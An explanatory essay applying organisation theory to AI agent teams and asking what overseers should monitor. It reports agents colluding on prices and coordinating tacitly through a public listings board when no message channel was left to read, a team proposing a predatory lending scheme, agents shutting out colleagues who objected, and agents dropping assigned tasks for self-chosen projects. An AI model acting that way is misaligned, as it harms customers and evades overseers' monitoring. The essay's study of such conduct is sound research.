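# Whether AI agents that coordinate by text form an organisation with its own goals, and what that means for monitoring their conversation

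## AI agent teams, their messages and the question of who acts

An AI agent team is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that work on a shared task and coordinate by sending each other text. Programmers are the main users so far, and researchers have run teams with as many as a thousand members. The agents divide and assign the work, check results and argue over what to do next. People mostly do these things in organisations, and some researchers have started to call the teams organisations too. Whether the word fits is a question for organisation theory and philosophy, but it also matters in practice to whoever supervises these teams and must decide what to look at.

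### What an agent is and what a team adds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act and observe the results. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report which the Australian government commissioned, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. In their terms, the harness is the software that runs the loop, and the scaffold is the extra software that supplies tools and memory. A system without the loop is not an agent by their definition.

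Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The model writes a command that runs the test. The harness executes the command and passes the error message to the model, which then edits a file and runs the test again. This can go on for hours without input from the programmer.

The model can consider only what fits in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. The window starts with instructions that set out the agent's role, its task and any rules, then fills with incoming messages, tool results and the agent's own earlier output. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) treats the context window as the agent's short-term memory, separate from what the model learned in training and from outside stores it can consult, such as documents. To call a tool, the model writes text in a fixed format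 that names the tool and fills in the details, and the software carries out the call. Before they act, many models also write out private reasoning that other agents do not see.

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as any system in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what the others do or know. Agents may communicate through messages in ordinary language, structured requests from one program to another, or a folder of files that they all read and write. A developer can run one specification ten times and get ten agents of the same design, each with its own context window and so its own information about the job. The transcript is the stored record of the messages between agents. Files, tool calls and private reasoning leave separate records, which the developer may not keep.

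In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani (2026) gives a programmer's reason for splitting a job among copies of the same model, which is that models do worse as their context fills up. An agent fixing the layout of a web page therefore works better without the project manager's strategy notes in its context. But a separate context also leaves out what other agents found an hour ago, unless somebody wrote those findings down where the agent will read them.

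### A lead with helpers, or peers in a channel

In one common arrangement, a single agent leads a team of temporary agents. Claude Code, the programming tool of the AI company Anthropic, offers a version of this as an experimental feature that users have to switch on. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead breaks the job into a shared task list and starts each teammate with a written brief. The teammate also loads the project's general instructions, but it gets none of the lead's earlier conversation. Each agent has a file that serves as its mailbox, and teammates can write to one another by name without going through the lead. Anthropic suggests using this to hunt for bugs, with five agents trying to disprove one another's theories. But no teammate can take over as lead or recruit teammates of its own, and when the session ends, the software deletes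 the team's configuration.

A teammate in planning mode has to send the lead a request for approval before it carries out its plan. When Osmani described the feature in February 2026, the lead could reject a plan and ask for a revision. In the current version, the software approves the request as soon as it arrives and the lead never reviews the plan, so the exchange still looks like a manager's decision even though no agent made one.

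Groups of peers with a shared channel are harder to find outside the laboratory. The nearest product is probably Slack Code, which the workplace-messaging company Slack announced in August 2026. It brings coding agents from several companies, including Claude Code, Devin and GitHub Copilot, into channels where a whole team of people can watch, steer and review the work (Nuñez, 2026, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*). The group is therefore a mix of people and agents, and the people do much of the coordinating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions Slack Code alongside OpenAI's dots, which give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. The paper notes that every agent in products like these acts for its own user, and that it is unclear how the agent should act for the group.

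Evidence about groups of peer agents with no people in the channel has to come from experiments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one in which 45 agents received the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a common forum. They were asked to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and to review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid, but there was otherwise no hierarchy. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, despite their identical instructions. With the stronger of the two models tested, the group found 266 flaws. Agents working alone on assigned sections of code found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. About half of the group's finds were outside the sections assigned to the solitary agents, and within those sections the two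 methods used about as much computing per flaw. The agents did divide the labour, but it is harder to say how much this helped.

Neither arrangement was widespread in the middle of 2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding tools that start worker agents were the main exception. The study covered only a selection of firms, and the field was changing quickly. By November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) described a team with one lead and 999 helpers.

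### Why organisation theorists might care

The Montreal School is a branch of organisation studies that James R. Taylor began at the Université de Montréal. Its members hold that organisations arise in communication and last only as long as communication keeps remaking them. In their account, live talk produces texts, which then steer later talk. The everyday view is that an organisation exists first and communication happens inside it. The Montreal School belongs to a wider family of views called the communicative constitution of organisation (CCO).

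The claim that communication can make an organisation is hard to test on human organisations, because they also have buildings, payrolls and staff who know one another in person. A sceptic can always say that these things hold a hospital together and that the talk is a by-product. (Montreal scholars would not readily accept this about the buildings, since on their view buildings and documents can also take part in communication.) Agent teams offer a clearer test because they have no bodies or shared building, and almost everything that passes between their members is text. If the claim is right, agents should be able to form an organisation by exchanging messages. If they exchange messages all day and still fall short of one, whatever is missing may well be something the theory has overlooked.

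The test is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the agents in a team, unlike human staff, are often copies of the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game, and 18 of them created a working copy of the code under the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This probably happened because copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, whereas an observer would assume that 18 employees who did this had agreed on the name beforehand. Some of what looks like organisation in an agent team may therefore not result from communication.

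Agents can also share information more easily than people can. Human organisations spend a lot of time in meetings before acting. Anthropic observes that, for an agent, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it, and a developer can freely copy an agent or give it a new job. Office routines that developed because explaining things is slow and staff are hard to replace may never develop in a team of agents, or may do so only because the model learned them from human writing.

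Nobody appears to have applied the Montreal School's theory directly to teams of AI agents. Some work treats these teams as organisations, but it starts from other definitions. Applying the school's claim to agents means extrapolating from a theory about human workplaces, and the claim could fail for agents even if it holds for people.

### Three questions that need separate answers

An agent team raises three separate questions: whether it is an organisation, whether it has a goal of its own, and whether an overseer should examine the conversation, the individual agents or something else. It is easy to run these together by arguing that a team that is an organisation must have aims, that those aims must be in its communication because that is where the team exists, and that anyone who wants to know them should therefore read the conversation.

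Whether a team of AI agents is an organisation depends on how its members and their decisions are connected, and on how strict a definition is used. Having a goal of its own is a stricter requirement, because the group would have to be guided by an aim that is neither its assigned task nor the sum of its members' individual aims. What an overseer should read is a practical question that depends on where problems appear and whether they appear early enough for someone to intervene.

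The team of 1,000 agents that Zhang and colleagues describe fairly clearly counts as an organisation, at least on a modest definition. It had to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's staff supplied 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the definitions and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. They made one agent the lead and told it to divide up the work, but gave no other guidance on how to organise. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, and they had the proof after 28.7 hours.

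Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, define an AI organisation as a system of agents that take on different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. The theorem team fits this definition, but the common goal can be an assigned one, and this team was given its goal as a list. The software also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going. Nothing that Zhang and colleagues report requires an aim beyond the assigned one to explain it. Even a stranger outcome would not establish that a team had a goal of its own. When a team in Shen and colleagues' study proposed a lending scheme aimed at low-income customers, which a single agent on the same model had refused to do, the cause may have been that agents with narrow jobs did not consider the scheme as a whole.

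Anthropic could supervise the thousand agents without deciding whether they made up a single actor. It ran each one in a sandbox, an isolated machine without internet access. An automatic classifier checked every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) and every file edit before it took effect, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. These controls tracked what the agents did, but they would also have caught much of what the agents told one another, because the agents had to run shell commands to leave notes in the shared database. In a team built like this, talking and acting are hard to separate, so an instruction to "read the conversation" leaves it unclear what to monitor.

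Agents can also produce a joint result that an overseer would want to know about even when there is little reason to call them an organisation. Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game as rival sellers with identical costs, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, which anyone reading their messages would have seen. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using the public listings board. With no messages to read, an overseer would have had to watch the prices to detect this. The sellers had no lead agent, and the high prices served each one's own profit, so there is no need to suppose that the group had a goal of its own.

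## How conversation and text make an organisation

The Montreal School has to explain how a brief conversation can produce a lasting organisation such as a bank. Taylor published a first answer in 1988, in a French collection of essays whose title translates as *An Organization is but a Fabric of Communication*. Bencherki, Basque and Kuhn (2022) report in *Introduction to the Routledge Handbook of the Communicative Constitution of Organization* that scholars often treat 2000 as the turning point, partly because Taylor and Elizabeth Van Every published *The Emergent Organization* that year. The explanation starts with an exchange between two people and ends with a collective that others can name, question and speak for.

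In an invented example of the steps, a bank employee asks four agents to prepare a marketing plan for a personal loan. One agent researches customers, one writes the advertising, one keeps the budget and one checks the work against lending rules. They share a message channel and a folder of files. Applying the theory to these agents is again an extrapolation.

### Attending to the same thing

The smallest unit in the theory is co-orientation, in which two participants attend to each other and to an object that concerns them both, such as a broken machine, a patient or the date of a meeting. Cooren, Kuhn and colleagues, in *Communication, Organizing and Organization*, describe it as people "tuning in" to one another while they work together. Participants usually take complementary positions towards the object, so that one asks and the other provides, or one proposes and the other approves.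 They don't have to agree about the object or understand it in the same way. A surgeon and a hospital accountant can coordinate over an operating theatre that means something different to each of them.

Cooren and colleagues treat any communicative act as the joint product of whoever performs it and whoever interprets or responds to it. A manager may intend a new policy as a suggestion, but if the staff obey it as an order, it has worked as an order.

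In the loan team, the research agent reports that customers who were overdrawn in the past three months answer loan offers more often than anyone else, and asks which group the campaign should target. The budget agent replies that there is money for 20,000 letters, just about enough for the overdrawn customers. The choice of customers is now a common object for the two agents. The research agent had not recommended any group, but the budget agent's reply has turned the finding into something close to a proposal to target overdrawn customers.

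### How talk leaves text behind

Taylor and Van Every distinguish conversation from text. Conversation is the live exchange between particular participants at a particular moment. Text is the content that the exchange draws on and leaves behind. Text can be unwritten, such as a phrase from last week's meeting that colleagues keep repeating.

The distinction between conversation and text is easy to miss with agents, because everything they exchange is typed. The same message can be part of a conversation, because one agent sends it to another and gets a response, and also a text, because anyone can read its content later, including an agent that took no part in the exchange.

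Conversation produces text, which Taylor and Van Every, quoted by Cooren and colleagues, also call the "raw material and principal preoccupation" of conversation. For example, people meet to discuss a budget, the discussion produces a revised budget, and next month's meeting is about the revision. Taylor and Van Every call this a "self-organizing loop". The loop can run without a designer because each round of talk supplies the material for the next, but it may run badly or give some people more influence than others.

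The invented team now goes round the loop once. The writing agent offers to open the letter with a promise of same-day money. The compliance agent asks for the interest rate to appear in the first paragraph, and adds that it has not yet checked whether the bank may single out customers who have been overdrawn. A few minutes later the research agent saves a four-line file called "summary" to the folder. The file lists the overdrawn customers as the target, the 20,000 letters, the same-day promise and the position of the interest rate, but leaves out the compliance agent's unanswered question.

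Overnight the software restarts the agents with empty context windows. In the morning they all read the folder but not the old channel. The writing agent drafts a letter and notes that it is "following the plan". When the research agent suggests text messages as well, the budget agent refuses because "the plan says letters". The compliance agent compares the draft with the plan, finds the interest rate in the right place and approves the letter.

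The summary became the plan because the other agents used it as one, and the loop explains how this could happen without any agent deciding it, and without a vote or an order. For Montreal scholars, talk in one room can affect work in another place or another year because a text can leave the situation that produced it. Doubts and unfinished business tend to stay behind, which explains what went missing from the summary. People who attended a meeting may remember that somebody objected, even if the minutes omit it. The restarted agents have only the summary, so a text may well influence a team like this more than it would a human committee.

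### From many texts to one speaker

One document and one team meeting are not enough to make a bank, so the theory has to explain how single events add up to something larger. Bencherki and colleagues describe this as the composition problem. The Montreal School's answer is that texts accumulate and refer to one another. Cooren and colleagues compare this to overlapping tiles, with each pairing of text and conversation partly covering the last, across many places of work. Researchers also use the term "metaconversation" for a network of conversations that take up earlier conversations and treat them as settled things to discuss. After enough of these exchanges, a single abstract picture of "us" and what "we" intend replaces a very large number of them, and people no longer need to recall who said what to whom.

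At that point members can speak for the whole. Taylor and Cooren argued in 1997 that the participants' relationship closes into a unit and their loyalty shifts to it, after which they may act as one corporate agent. The sociologist Deirdre Boden reached a similar view in an early study of a university, based on recordings of ordinary work. As Bisel (2010) recounts in *A Communicative Ontology of Organization?*, she analysed employees' talk in a budget meeting and concluded that the university was acting through that talk, which was not a symptom of a separate organisation.

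By the afternoon, the loan team's folder holds a letter, a mailing list, a spending sheet and a compliance note, all citing the plan. The bank employee asks what happened to an earlier idea for posters in the branches. The writing agent answers that "the marketing team decided against posters". In fact, the budget agent had left posters out of the spending sheet and the others had copied its figures. The employee accepts the answer and writes back to "the team". According to the Montreal School, a collective actor is present in an exchange like this, where one party speaks for it and another goes along. That view doesn't settle whether the four agents would also pass stricter tests for an organisation, or for a group agent as philosophers use the term.

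Some texts matter much more than others in this process. In *A communicative theory of the firm*, Timothy Kuhn (2008) built a theory of companies around the concept of an "authoritative text". In *5 Questions with Tim Kuhn*, an interview for the US National Communication Association, Kuhn describes it as a small set of central statements about what the organisation is, where it should go and why, and how it will get there. The authoritative text is an abstraction, so it is unlikely to be found in a single file. A mission statement and the stories staff tell about the organisation may each express part of it.

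Kuhn is mostly interested in who gets to write the text that defines an organisation. One of his studies follows a business accelerator in Boulder, Colorado, where 10 to 12 teams of founders spend three months trying to turn an idea into a company. The founders tend to think that they alone set the direction, but they end up arguing about what the company is when their first idea fails, the mentors disagree with one another or an investor insists on a seat on the board. The accelerator also gives founders standard tools for displaying and testing a business model. Kuhn counts these tools among the authors too, though their influence goes unnoticed.

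By this measure, the loan team's plan is a poor candidate for an authoritative text. It covers the means and part of the direction, but not what the team is or why it exists. It would come closer to Kuhn's idea if the writing agent added the line "we help overdrawn customers get back on their feet" and the other agents began citing it to settle disputes. The compliance agent might prefer "we sell loans that people can repay", which would favour a different mailing list. In a struggle over the authoritative text, agents compete to have sentences like these adopted, and the one they adopt may not describe what the team is actually doing.

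### Making documents speak

When the budget agent refused to pay for text messages because "the plan says letters", it did what François Cooren, a former student of Taylor's, calls ventriloquism. It made the plan speak, as a ventriloquist does with a dummy, and the refusal carried more weight than "I would rather not" would have done.

Bencherki and colleagues write that anyone who acts can also be described as a "passer", through whom someone or something else acts. The budget agent would have had no reason to refuse if the summary had not mentioned letters, so an observer can describe the refusal as the agent's act, an effect of the plan, or something "the team" did. Cooren does not think one of these descriptions has to be the right one in advance. Participants work out which to accept as they go, and they often disagree. For example, an employee who says "I'm only following the rules"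 is asking others to accept one description over another.

Cooren and colleagues think this way of talking discourages treating paperwork as a person, since it lets a researcher trace the influence of a strategy or a mission to occasions when somebody invoked it, without supposing that the organisation has a mind. The same approach gives an account of authority. An organisation chart may give a manager the right to decide, but that right makes a difference only when somebody relies on it and others yield.

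Ventriloquism also leaves room for error, which matters in a team whose members seldom check each other's claims. If the writing agent wrongly claimed that "the plan requires a red envelope" and the others ordered red envelopes, they would be acting on the plan's authority even though the plan contains no such requirement. The only way to catch the error is to compare the agent's claim with the plan file.

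### What the theory assumes

Cooren and colleagues list six premises that most CCO researchers accept, and offer these as an invitation to further work, not as a test that a study must pass:

1. The research examines communicational events, such as a meeting or the use of a form, as parts of an ongoing stream of practice.
2. Communication includes far more than words. Clothes, gestures, furniture and buildings can all carry an organisation's values.
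3. Participants produce the meaning of an act together, so it may differ from what any of them intended.
4. Who or what is acting is always an open question, and the answer may include a document or a technology.
5. The analysis never leaves the realm of communicational events, even when it deals with power or money.
6. Neither organising, the activity, nor organisation, the entity, takes priority. Researchers have to explain both.

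Three main schools share this common ground but disagree about who or what communicates. In the four-flow model of Robert McPhee and Pamela Zaug, a complex organisation needs four kinds of communication: to recruit and keep members, to design its own structure, to adjust the work as problems arise, and to place itself among other institutions. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that organisations consist only of decisions. *Communicative Constitution of Organization (CCO)* (Cooren, Sergi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a decision in this sense makes known both what was chosen and what was passed over, and that later decisions build on it. The thoughts and intentions of the people involved lie outside the system. The Montreal School starts from interaction of any kind, and is the most willing of the three to count tools and documents as participants. The choice of school would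 make a large difference to whether a team of AI agents counts as an organisation. McPhee holds that only humans can understand communication, which seems to exclude a team with no people in it. Luhmann's theory has no obvious need for that restriction, and the Montreal School had dropped it for documents and machines long before language models existed.

### Where the meaning is

*The Communicative Constitution of Organization, Organizing, and Organizationality* (Schoeneborn, Kuhn and Kärreman, 2019) locates meaning in practices, in which people take part along with objects, technologies and texts, rather than in people's heads or the messages they exchange. On this account, organising comes from communicative acts together with their context. The school therefore does not treat a complete set of messages as a complete organisation.

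If a second team wrote the same four-line summary as the loan team, word for word, but never opened the file again, only the loan team's summary would be a plan. It is a plan because the writing agent drafted from it, the budget agent based its refusals on it and the compliance agent checked work against it. Someone who had only the first day's messages could not tell which team had produced them. The second day's record would help a great deal, but it would still not show everything the agents relied on, such as the restart that cut them off from the old channel.

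It would also be a mistake to look for the organisation in the participants' understanding, as an older tradition in organisation studies did when it took an organisation to be roughly what its members believe it to be. Bencherki and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by what communication can do when no one is there to interpret it. A warning sign still warns and a table can still be used in calculations, whatever anyone is thinking. Anyone applying the theory to agents can therefore ask what their messages do before settling whether a language model understands them. For the same reason, an agent's private reasoning gives no special insight into what the team is.

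The school's research habits probably encouraged the quick reading. Its researchers have tended to record meetings and analyse the talk, and other scholars have criticised them for neglecting everything else. Cooren and colleagues concede that most work in the field still deals almost entirely with words, despite the second premise. More recent studies have used archives, interviews and photographs.

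### Whether communication is enough

The best-known criticisms appeared together in 2010, in a forum in *Management Communication Quarterly*. Bisel, an organisational communication researcher who is sympathetic to the approach, thinks it confuses necessary and sufficient conditions. Bisel accepts that an organisation can't exist without communication. But theories in the style of Taylor and Van Every seem to assume that the right sort of talk also guarantees an organisation, which Bisel thinks is false.

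One argument is that talk can wreck coordination. Poor communication at work causes mistakes and wasted effort, and if it gets bad enough, it becomes doubtful whether any organising is going on. The loan team could easily have reached that point if each agent had saved its own summary and cited only that. The team would then have been less organised, even though its agents sent more messages.

Montreal scholars reply that order and disorder occur together. Words can always mean more than their author intended, so any message may organise some things and disrupt others. François Cooren and a co-author give the example of a lumberjack who clears an area as instructed, which creates order for the company and disorder for the animals that live there. The reply fits the loan team's summary, which helped the writing agent and derailed the compliance check. But it doesn't answer Bisel's question,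 because if every exchange contains both order and disorder, the theory still has to specify how much order an organisation requires, and of what kind. Bisel's amendment, that communication is necessary for organisation but does not guarantee it, looks right for agent teams at least, since agents can exchange many messages and accomplish nothing together.

According to Bisel, Reed (2009) made a different objection in the same forum, arguing in *Is communication constitutive of organization?* that the approach plays down material constraint. The loan team could send 20,000 letters because the bank had set aside enough money for that many before any agent mentioned a letter. Whoever configured the software also decided which agents could save files to the folder. If only the research agent could do so, that would largely explain why its summary became the plan, and the agents might never have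 discussed the permission.

The school's answer, in its fifth premise, is to count material things as part of communication. A building takes part in an organisation by sheltering people, steering them along corridors or impressing visitors. Money and job titles make a difference when someone invokes them and others respond. Some Montreal researchers have since gone further and treat communication itself as material, which leaves no separate physical world for it to neglect. Cooren and colleagues expected the fifth premise to be the hardest to accept. One problem is that the more the word "communication" covers, the less it explains to say that communication makes organisations. If the definition is broad enough, even the prices that Anthropic's rival sellers posted on the listings board were communicative acts, and it is hard to think of any coordination that would count against the theory.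 A narrower definition would exclude some constraints, such as the bank's budget, which limits the campaign whether or not anyone mentions it.

Explaining why companies exist is a related weak spot for communication theory. Economists usually point to the cost of making a separate contract for every task, or to the capabilities that a company builds up over time. Cooren and colleagues admitted that communication theorists had yet to offer a compelling alternative. Kuhn has kept working on one, and his *What Do Corporations Want?* (2024) centres it on the authority that shapes a corporation's identity and activities.

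Bencherki and colleagues attribute to Reed another complaint, that this research describes how people organise without taking a position on whether they do it well or ethically. They largely accept the complaint and say that critical work in the field is just beginning. For example, an accurate account of how the loan team's summary became the plan can leave open whether the bank should be sending such letters to people who are short of money.

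Bisel's last charge is reductionism, or explaining something complicated by a single cause. Bisel calls communication "a sine qua non of organization", meaning one necessary condition among several. In the same issue, *Communicative constitution of organization is a question* (Putnam and Nicotera, 2010) described the field as a collection of perspectives that share the question of what part communication plays in an organisation's existence. This is a fair defence of the field as a whole, since sharing a question does not commit people to a single-cause answer. It is a weaker defence of Taylor, who claimed in a 1988 title that an organisation is nothing but a fabric of communication.

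John Sillince, another contributor to the forum, objected that the four-flow model does not distinguish organisations from markets, communities or social movements, since people coordinate through communication in all of them. Bencherki and colleagues reply for the field that being an organisation is a matter of degree, and that a street protest or an online network can have some of the features without the rest. This view does not define exactly where organisations begin, but it makes the theory much easier to apply to a group of agents, because one can ask which features the group has and how strongly.

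## Whether a team of AI agents meets the tests for an organisation

If being an organisation is a matter of degree, a test has to specify what to measure. In *Fluidity, Identity, and Organizationality*, Dobusch and Schoeneborn (2015) propose the word "organisationality" for this degree and judge it by three criteria, which are probably the most usable in CCO research.

One criterion is linked decisions, meaning that members' decisions build on earlier ones. Friends who help somebody move house can do this for an afternoon, but few people would call them an organisation. The second is attribution to a collective actor, meaning that people treat the group as something that acts, for example by giving it credit or blame. They commonly do this with companies but not with markets. The third is identity claims, which are statements about what the group is or does, and which count for little until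 other people accept them.

Dobusch and Schoeneborn call each criterion necessary but not sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that organisationality comes in degrees, because a group that missed one criterion entirely would seem to have none. It is easier to score each criterion separately and treat the scores as a profile.

### A group with no membership list

Dobusch and Schoeneborn applied their criteria to Anonymous, a hacker collective that grew out of an online image board around 2006. Anonymous has no formal members. Its supporters hide their names, often from one another, and anyone can announce an attack on its behalf. From 111 operations between 2006 and 2013, the researchers picked eight in which it was unclear whether Anonymous was responsible and studied two of them closely.

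In February 2011, a letter threatening the Westboro Baptist Church, an American church known for its hostility to gay people, appeared on a website where anyone could post. Several news outlets attributed the letter to Anonymous. The next day, a press release on the same site denied this and accused the church of faking the letter. Journalists had no good reason to believe one post over the other. The argument died down only after a hacker repeated the denial and defaced the church's website during a live radio interview.

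The other dispute was over a plan to take down Facebook on 5 November 2011. A Twitter account that journalists trusted called the plan a fake, then conceded a few hours later that "some Anons" were behind it. The day before the planned attack, other hackers published the name, address and telephone number of the person they held responsible and said it was not an Anonymous operation.

Dobusch and Schoeneborn found 127 identity claims in the two episodes. They coded whether each claim described what Anonymous was or what it was not, and whether it only asserted something or changed the situation by being made. Plain assertions settled neither dispute. Each dispute ended, at least for a while, with a carefully prepared act that outsiders could check. They conclude that a group can do without a procedure for admitting members, as long as it can sometimes exclude people.

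The study of Anonymous covered only public messages, although the hackers interviewed for it considered private chat rooms important for planning. It is therefore better evidence of how Anonymous came to count as an actor than of how it made decisions. The reverse tends to be true for a team of AI agents, because researchers can often read its internal messages but few outsiders ever deal with it.

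### Three agent teams

Applying these criteria to AI agents is again an extrapolation, so the ratings in the table are debatable. The lead-agent team is the kind that Claude Code offers. The consultancy comes from Shen and colleagues, and the group of peers is Anthropic's set of 45 bug-hunting agents that share a forum.

| Team | Linked decisions | Attribution to a collective actor | Identity claims |
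|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent whose helpers vanish after the task | Strong during the job, with little carried over to the next | Weak, because the user mostly deals with the lead | None needed |
| Consultancy with fixed roles and email | Strong | Moderate, but inside a simulation | Weak, although agents do exclude colleagues |
| Large group of peers with a forum | Moderate | Weak, apart from a joint total of flaws found | None reported |

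A lead agent's task list is close to a record of linked decisions, because what one helper finds can change what the lead asks of another. But when the session ends, only files are passed on to the next team.

The consultancy has managers, specialists and interns, and each agent can email the others on its contact list. A client sends a request for proposals. In one scenario, the client is a regional bank that wants more market share and higher profits. One agent drafts an idea, others improve it, and a communications director writes the final document. Attribution scores higher here because the client deals with the consultancy as a single body. But the client is fictional, so nobody outside the experiment had to decide whether to trust or blame the consultancy.

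Some agents refused to work on a proposal or objected to it on ethical grounds. Their colleagues stopped emailing them and passed the work among those still willing to take part. This had much the same effect as the hackers' exposure of the Facebook plotter, since in both cases participants decided who no longer belonged. But the hackers also said publicly what Anonymous did not do, while the agents made no claim about the consultancy that anyone could accept or dispute.

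Agents on the forum reviewed one another's findings, so at least some of their decisions were linked. Outsiders would presumably hear about a flaw from Anthropic rather than from the group.

When a much larger agent team attracted public attention, accounts differed on who deserved the credit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of roughly 10,000 agents that exchanged 2.7 million messages and resolved a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The company credits the proof to "our system". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* names the start-up as the solver and its internal model as the author of the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents found the solution under the direction of mathematicians at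 OpenAI, though the line beneath the headline credits only the mathematicians. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the agents and identifies them as OpenAI's.

None of the three reports treats the agents as an actor separate from OpenAI. This coverage does not show that the agents were poorly organised, because newspapers also name the company when people in its laboratory discover something. OpenAI's own account comes closest to an identity claim when it denies that "We (the researchers and the agents)" had seen a rival's unpublished work, but the company made that statement, and its "we" includes people.

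### Organisation without a collective actor

Low scores for attribution may matter less than Dobusch and Schoeneborn suggest. In *Organization without actorhood*, Grothe-Hammer studied the group that handles safety at a large event arena, which can have 60,000 or more visitors at a time. At least nine organisations take part, among them the police, the fire service and the company that runs the arena. They meet before every event, agree on rules and check that the others follow them. In an emergency they form a joint command board. The fire service has the legal power to decide alone whether to enter the crowd after somebody lights a flare, but in practice it leaves the decision to the board.

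The group has members, rules, a hierarchy and monitoring, but outsiders do not see it as an actor. To get crowds safely to the underground station, the group began closing the VIP car park after events, which annoyed some important guests. They couldn't work out who had made the decision, so they complained to the police, the transport company, the arena operator and the city. An employee of the arena operator explained that this was an advantage because the mayor had nobody to pressure.

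Grothe-Hammer calls this a "first-degree organization", a complex system of linked decisions that outsiders do not recognise as an actor. The arena is a convincing counterexample, though only a single one, to Dobusch and Schoeneborn's expectation that organisation without actorhood would be makeshift and short-lived. But its members are organisations with names, staff and legal duties, and Grothe-Hammer leaves open whether individuals could do the same. One fire officer already thought of the group as almost an organisation itself, so it may be becoming an actor.

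This category suits agent teams better than the full set of criteria does. A lead agent and its helpers can make hundreds of linked decisions without a name or a reputation. But Grothe-Hammer also requires that an organisation be able to make its own decisions, including decisions about its structure, and many agent teams would struggle to meet this condition.

### The argument from shared problems

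*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, makes a simpler case for calling agent teams organisations. It argues that any system of several agents with a goal has to solve the same problems, whether its members are people or software. Organisation theorists' lists of these problems usually include dividing up the work, assigning it, getting information to whoever needs it and giving members a reason to contribute.

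The paper's evidence comes from an existing catalogue of failures in 1,642 execution traces, which are records of what agent systems did as they ran. The failures can be sorted "almost perfectly" under the universal problems, but this is not very surprising, because the headings are broad enough to cover almost any kind of failure. For example, if an agent loses an instruction because its context window is full, that could count as a failure to provide information or as a fault in one agent.

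Even a perfect fit would show only that agent teams and human organisations share some problems. The claim in the paper's title follows only if an organisation is any group of agents with a goal, and that definition would also include the friends with the moving van. The argument still gives researchers a good reason to try organisation theory on agent teams, and it can be sound whether or not anyone treats a team as an actor.

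The paper leaves open which solutions will work for agents, and copying human ones looks risky. In simulations and tests with real agents, Liu (2026) found that teams modelled on human arrangements often did worse. They lost information when one agent handed work to another, and they spent effort on checking. Their deliberations also tended to be correlated, which makes a second opinion much less useful. Teams did better when they kept a shared record that all agents could inspect. If Liu is right, agent teams and companies can need quite different structures to solve the same problem.

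### Organisation as a file

Some engineers use the word for something that exists before the agents have exchanged a single message. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, define an organisation as

O = (R, μ, κ, ρ).

Here R is a set of roles from the management researcher Meredith Belbin's list of nine team roles. The function μ assigns a language model to each role, and κ is one way of coordinating, such as direct supervision. The last element, ρ, labels each role as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed, and at most one role can be accountable.

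All of this is set in a configuration file. The software checks the file, creates the agents and then runs a separate procedure to combine their work, such as a vote or a debate. A developer can change that procedure without changing the organisation. One of the ready-made organisations is modelled on the ministries of Tang-dynasty China.

*From Skills to Talent* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats messages between agents as mere interaction, and reserves the term "AI organisation" for how a workforce of agents is structured and managed. The Montreal School takes the opposite view, because it regards the file as only a text until somebody acts on it.

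In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues moved the "accountable" label from one agent to another while keeping the procedure the same. The move changed the results only when the procedure passed the final work through the accountable agent, and then only because a different model ended up doing that work. The experiments were small, but they lend some support to the Montreal school's account of authority, in which a manager's right to decide matters only when somebody relies on it. The support is only partial, because the label took effect through a route in the program, which the agents never had to discuss.

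### The designer wrote the structure first

One objection to Chen and colleagues' definition is that the agents' talk may create nothing if a programmer has already written their roles, hierarchy and rules. The agents may then be carrying out a design, as a washing machine carries out a programme.

But many human organisations also start from somebody else's design. A new branch of a restaurant chain is still organised, even though head office wrote its job descriptions, menu and manual before hiring the first cook. How far a group can change its arrangements afterwards matters more, and Grothe-Hammer's condition addresses this. The arena group easily meets that condition, because it tested its plan for the underground station over several months and revised it.

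Agent teams vary a good deal on this point. Claude Code gives its helpers almost no say. The consultancy's agents had fixed roles but changed who was in touch with whom. *Agensh* (2026) describes a system that gives agents more say. Each of up to 1,024 agents proposes its own work, claims it in a shared record, does it and checks the result. No manager hands out the tasks, but the designers supplied the sequence of steps, the shared workspace and the message system, so the agents divide the labour within a structure they did not build.

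Agents can also develop arrangements that no designer planned. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) argues that coordination can create shared commitments beyond the tasks users assigned, and that notes and role assignments carry those commitments into later work. In an incident Sunehag cites, agents in hundreds of separate runs used shared files as message boards, and some abandoned their own tasks for joint projects they read about there.

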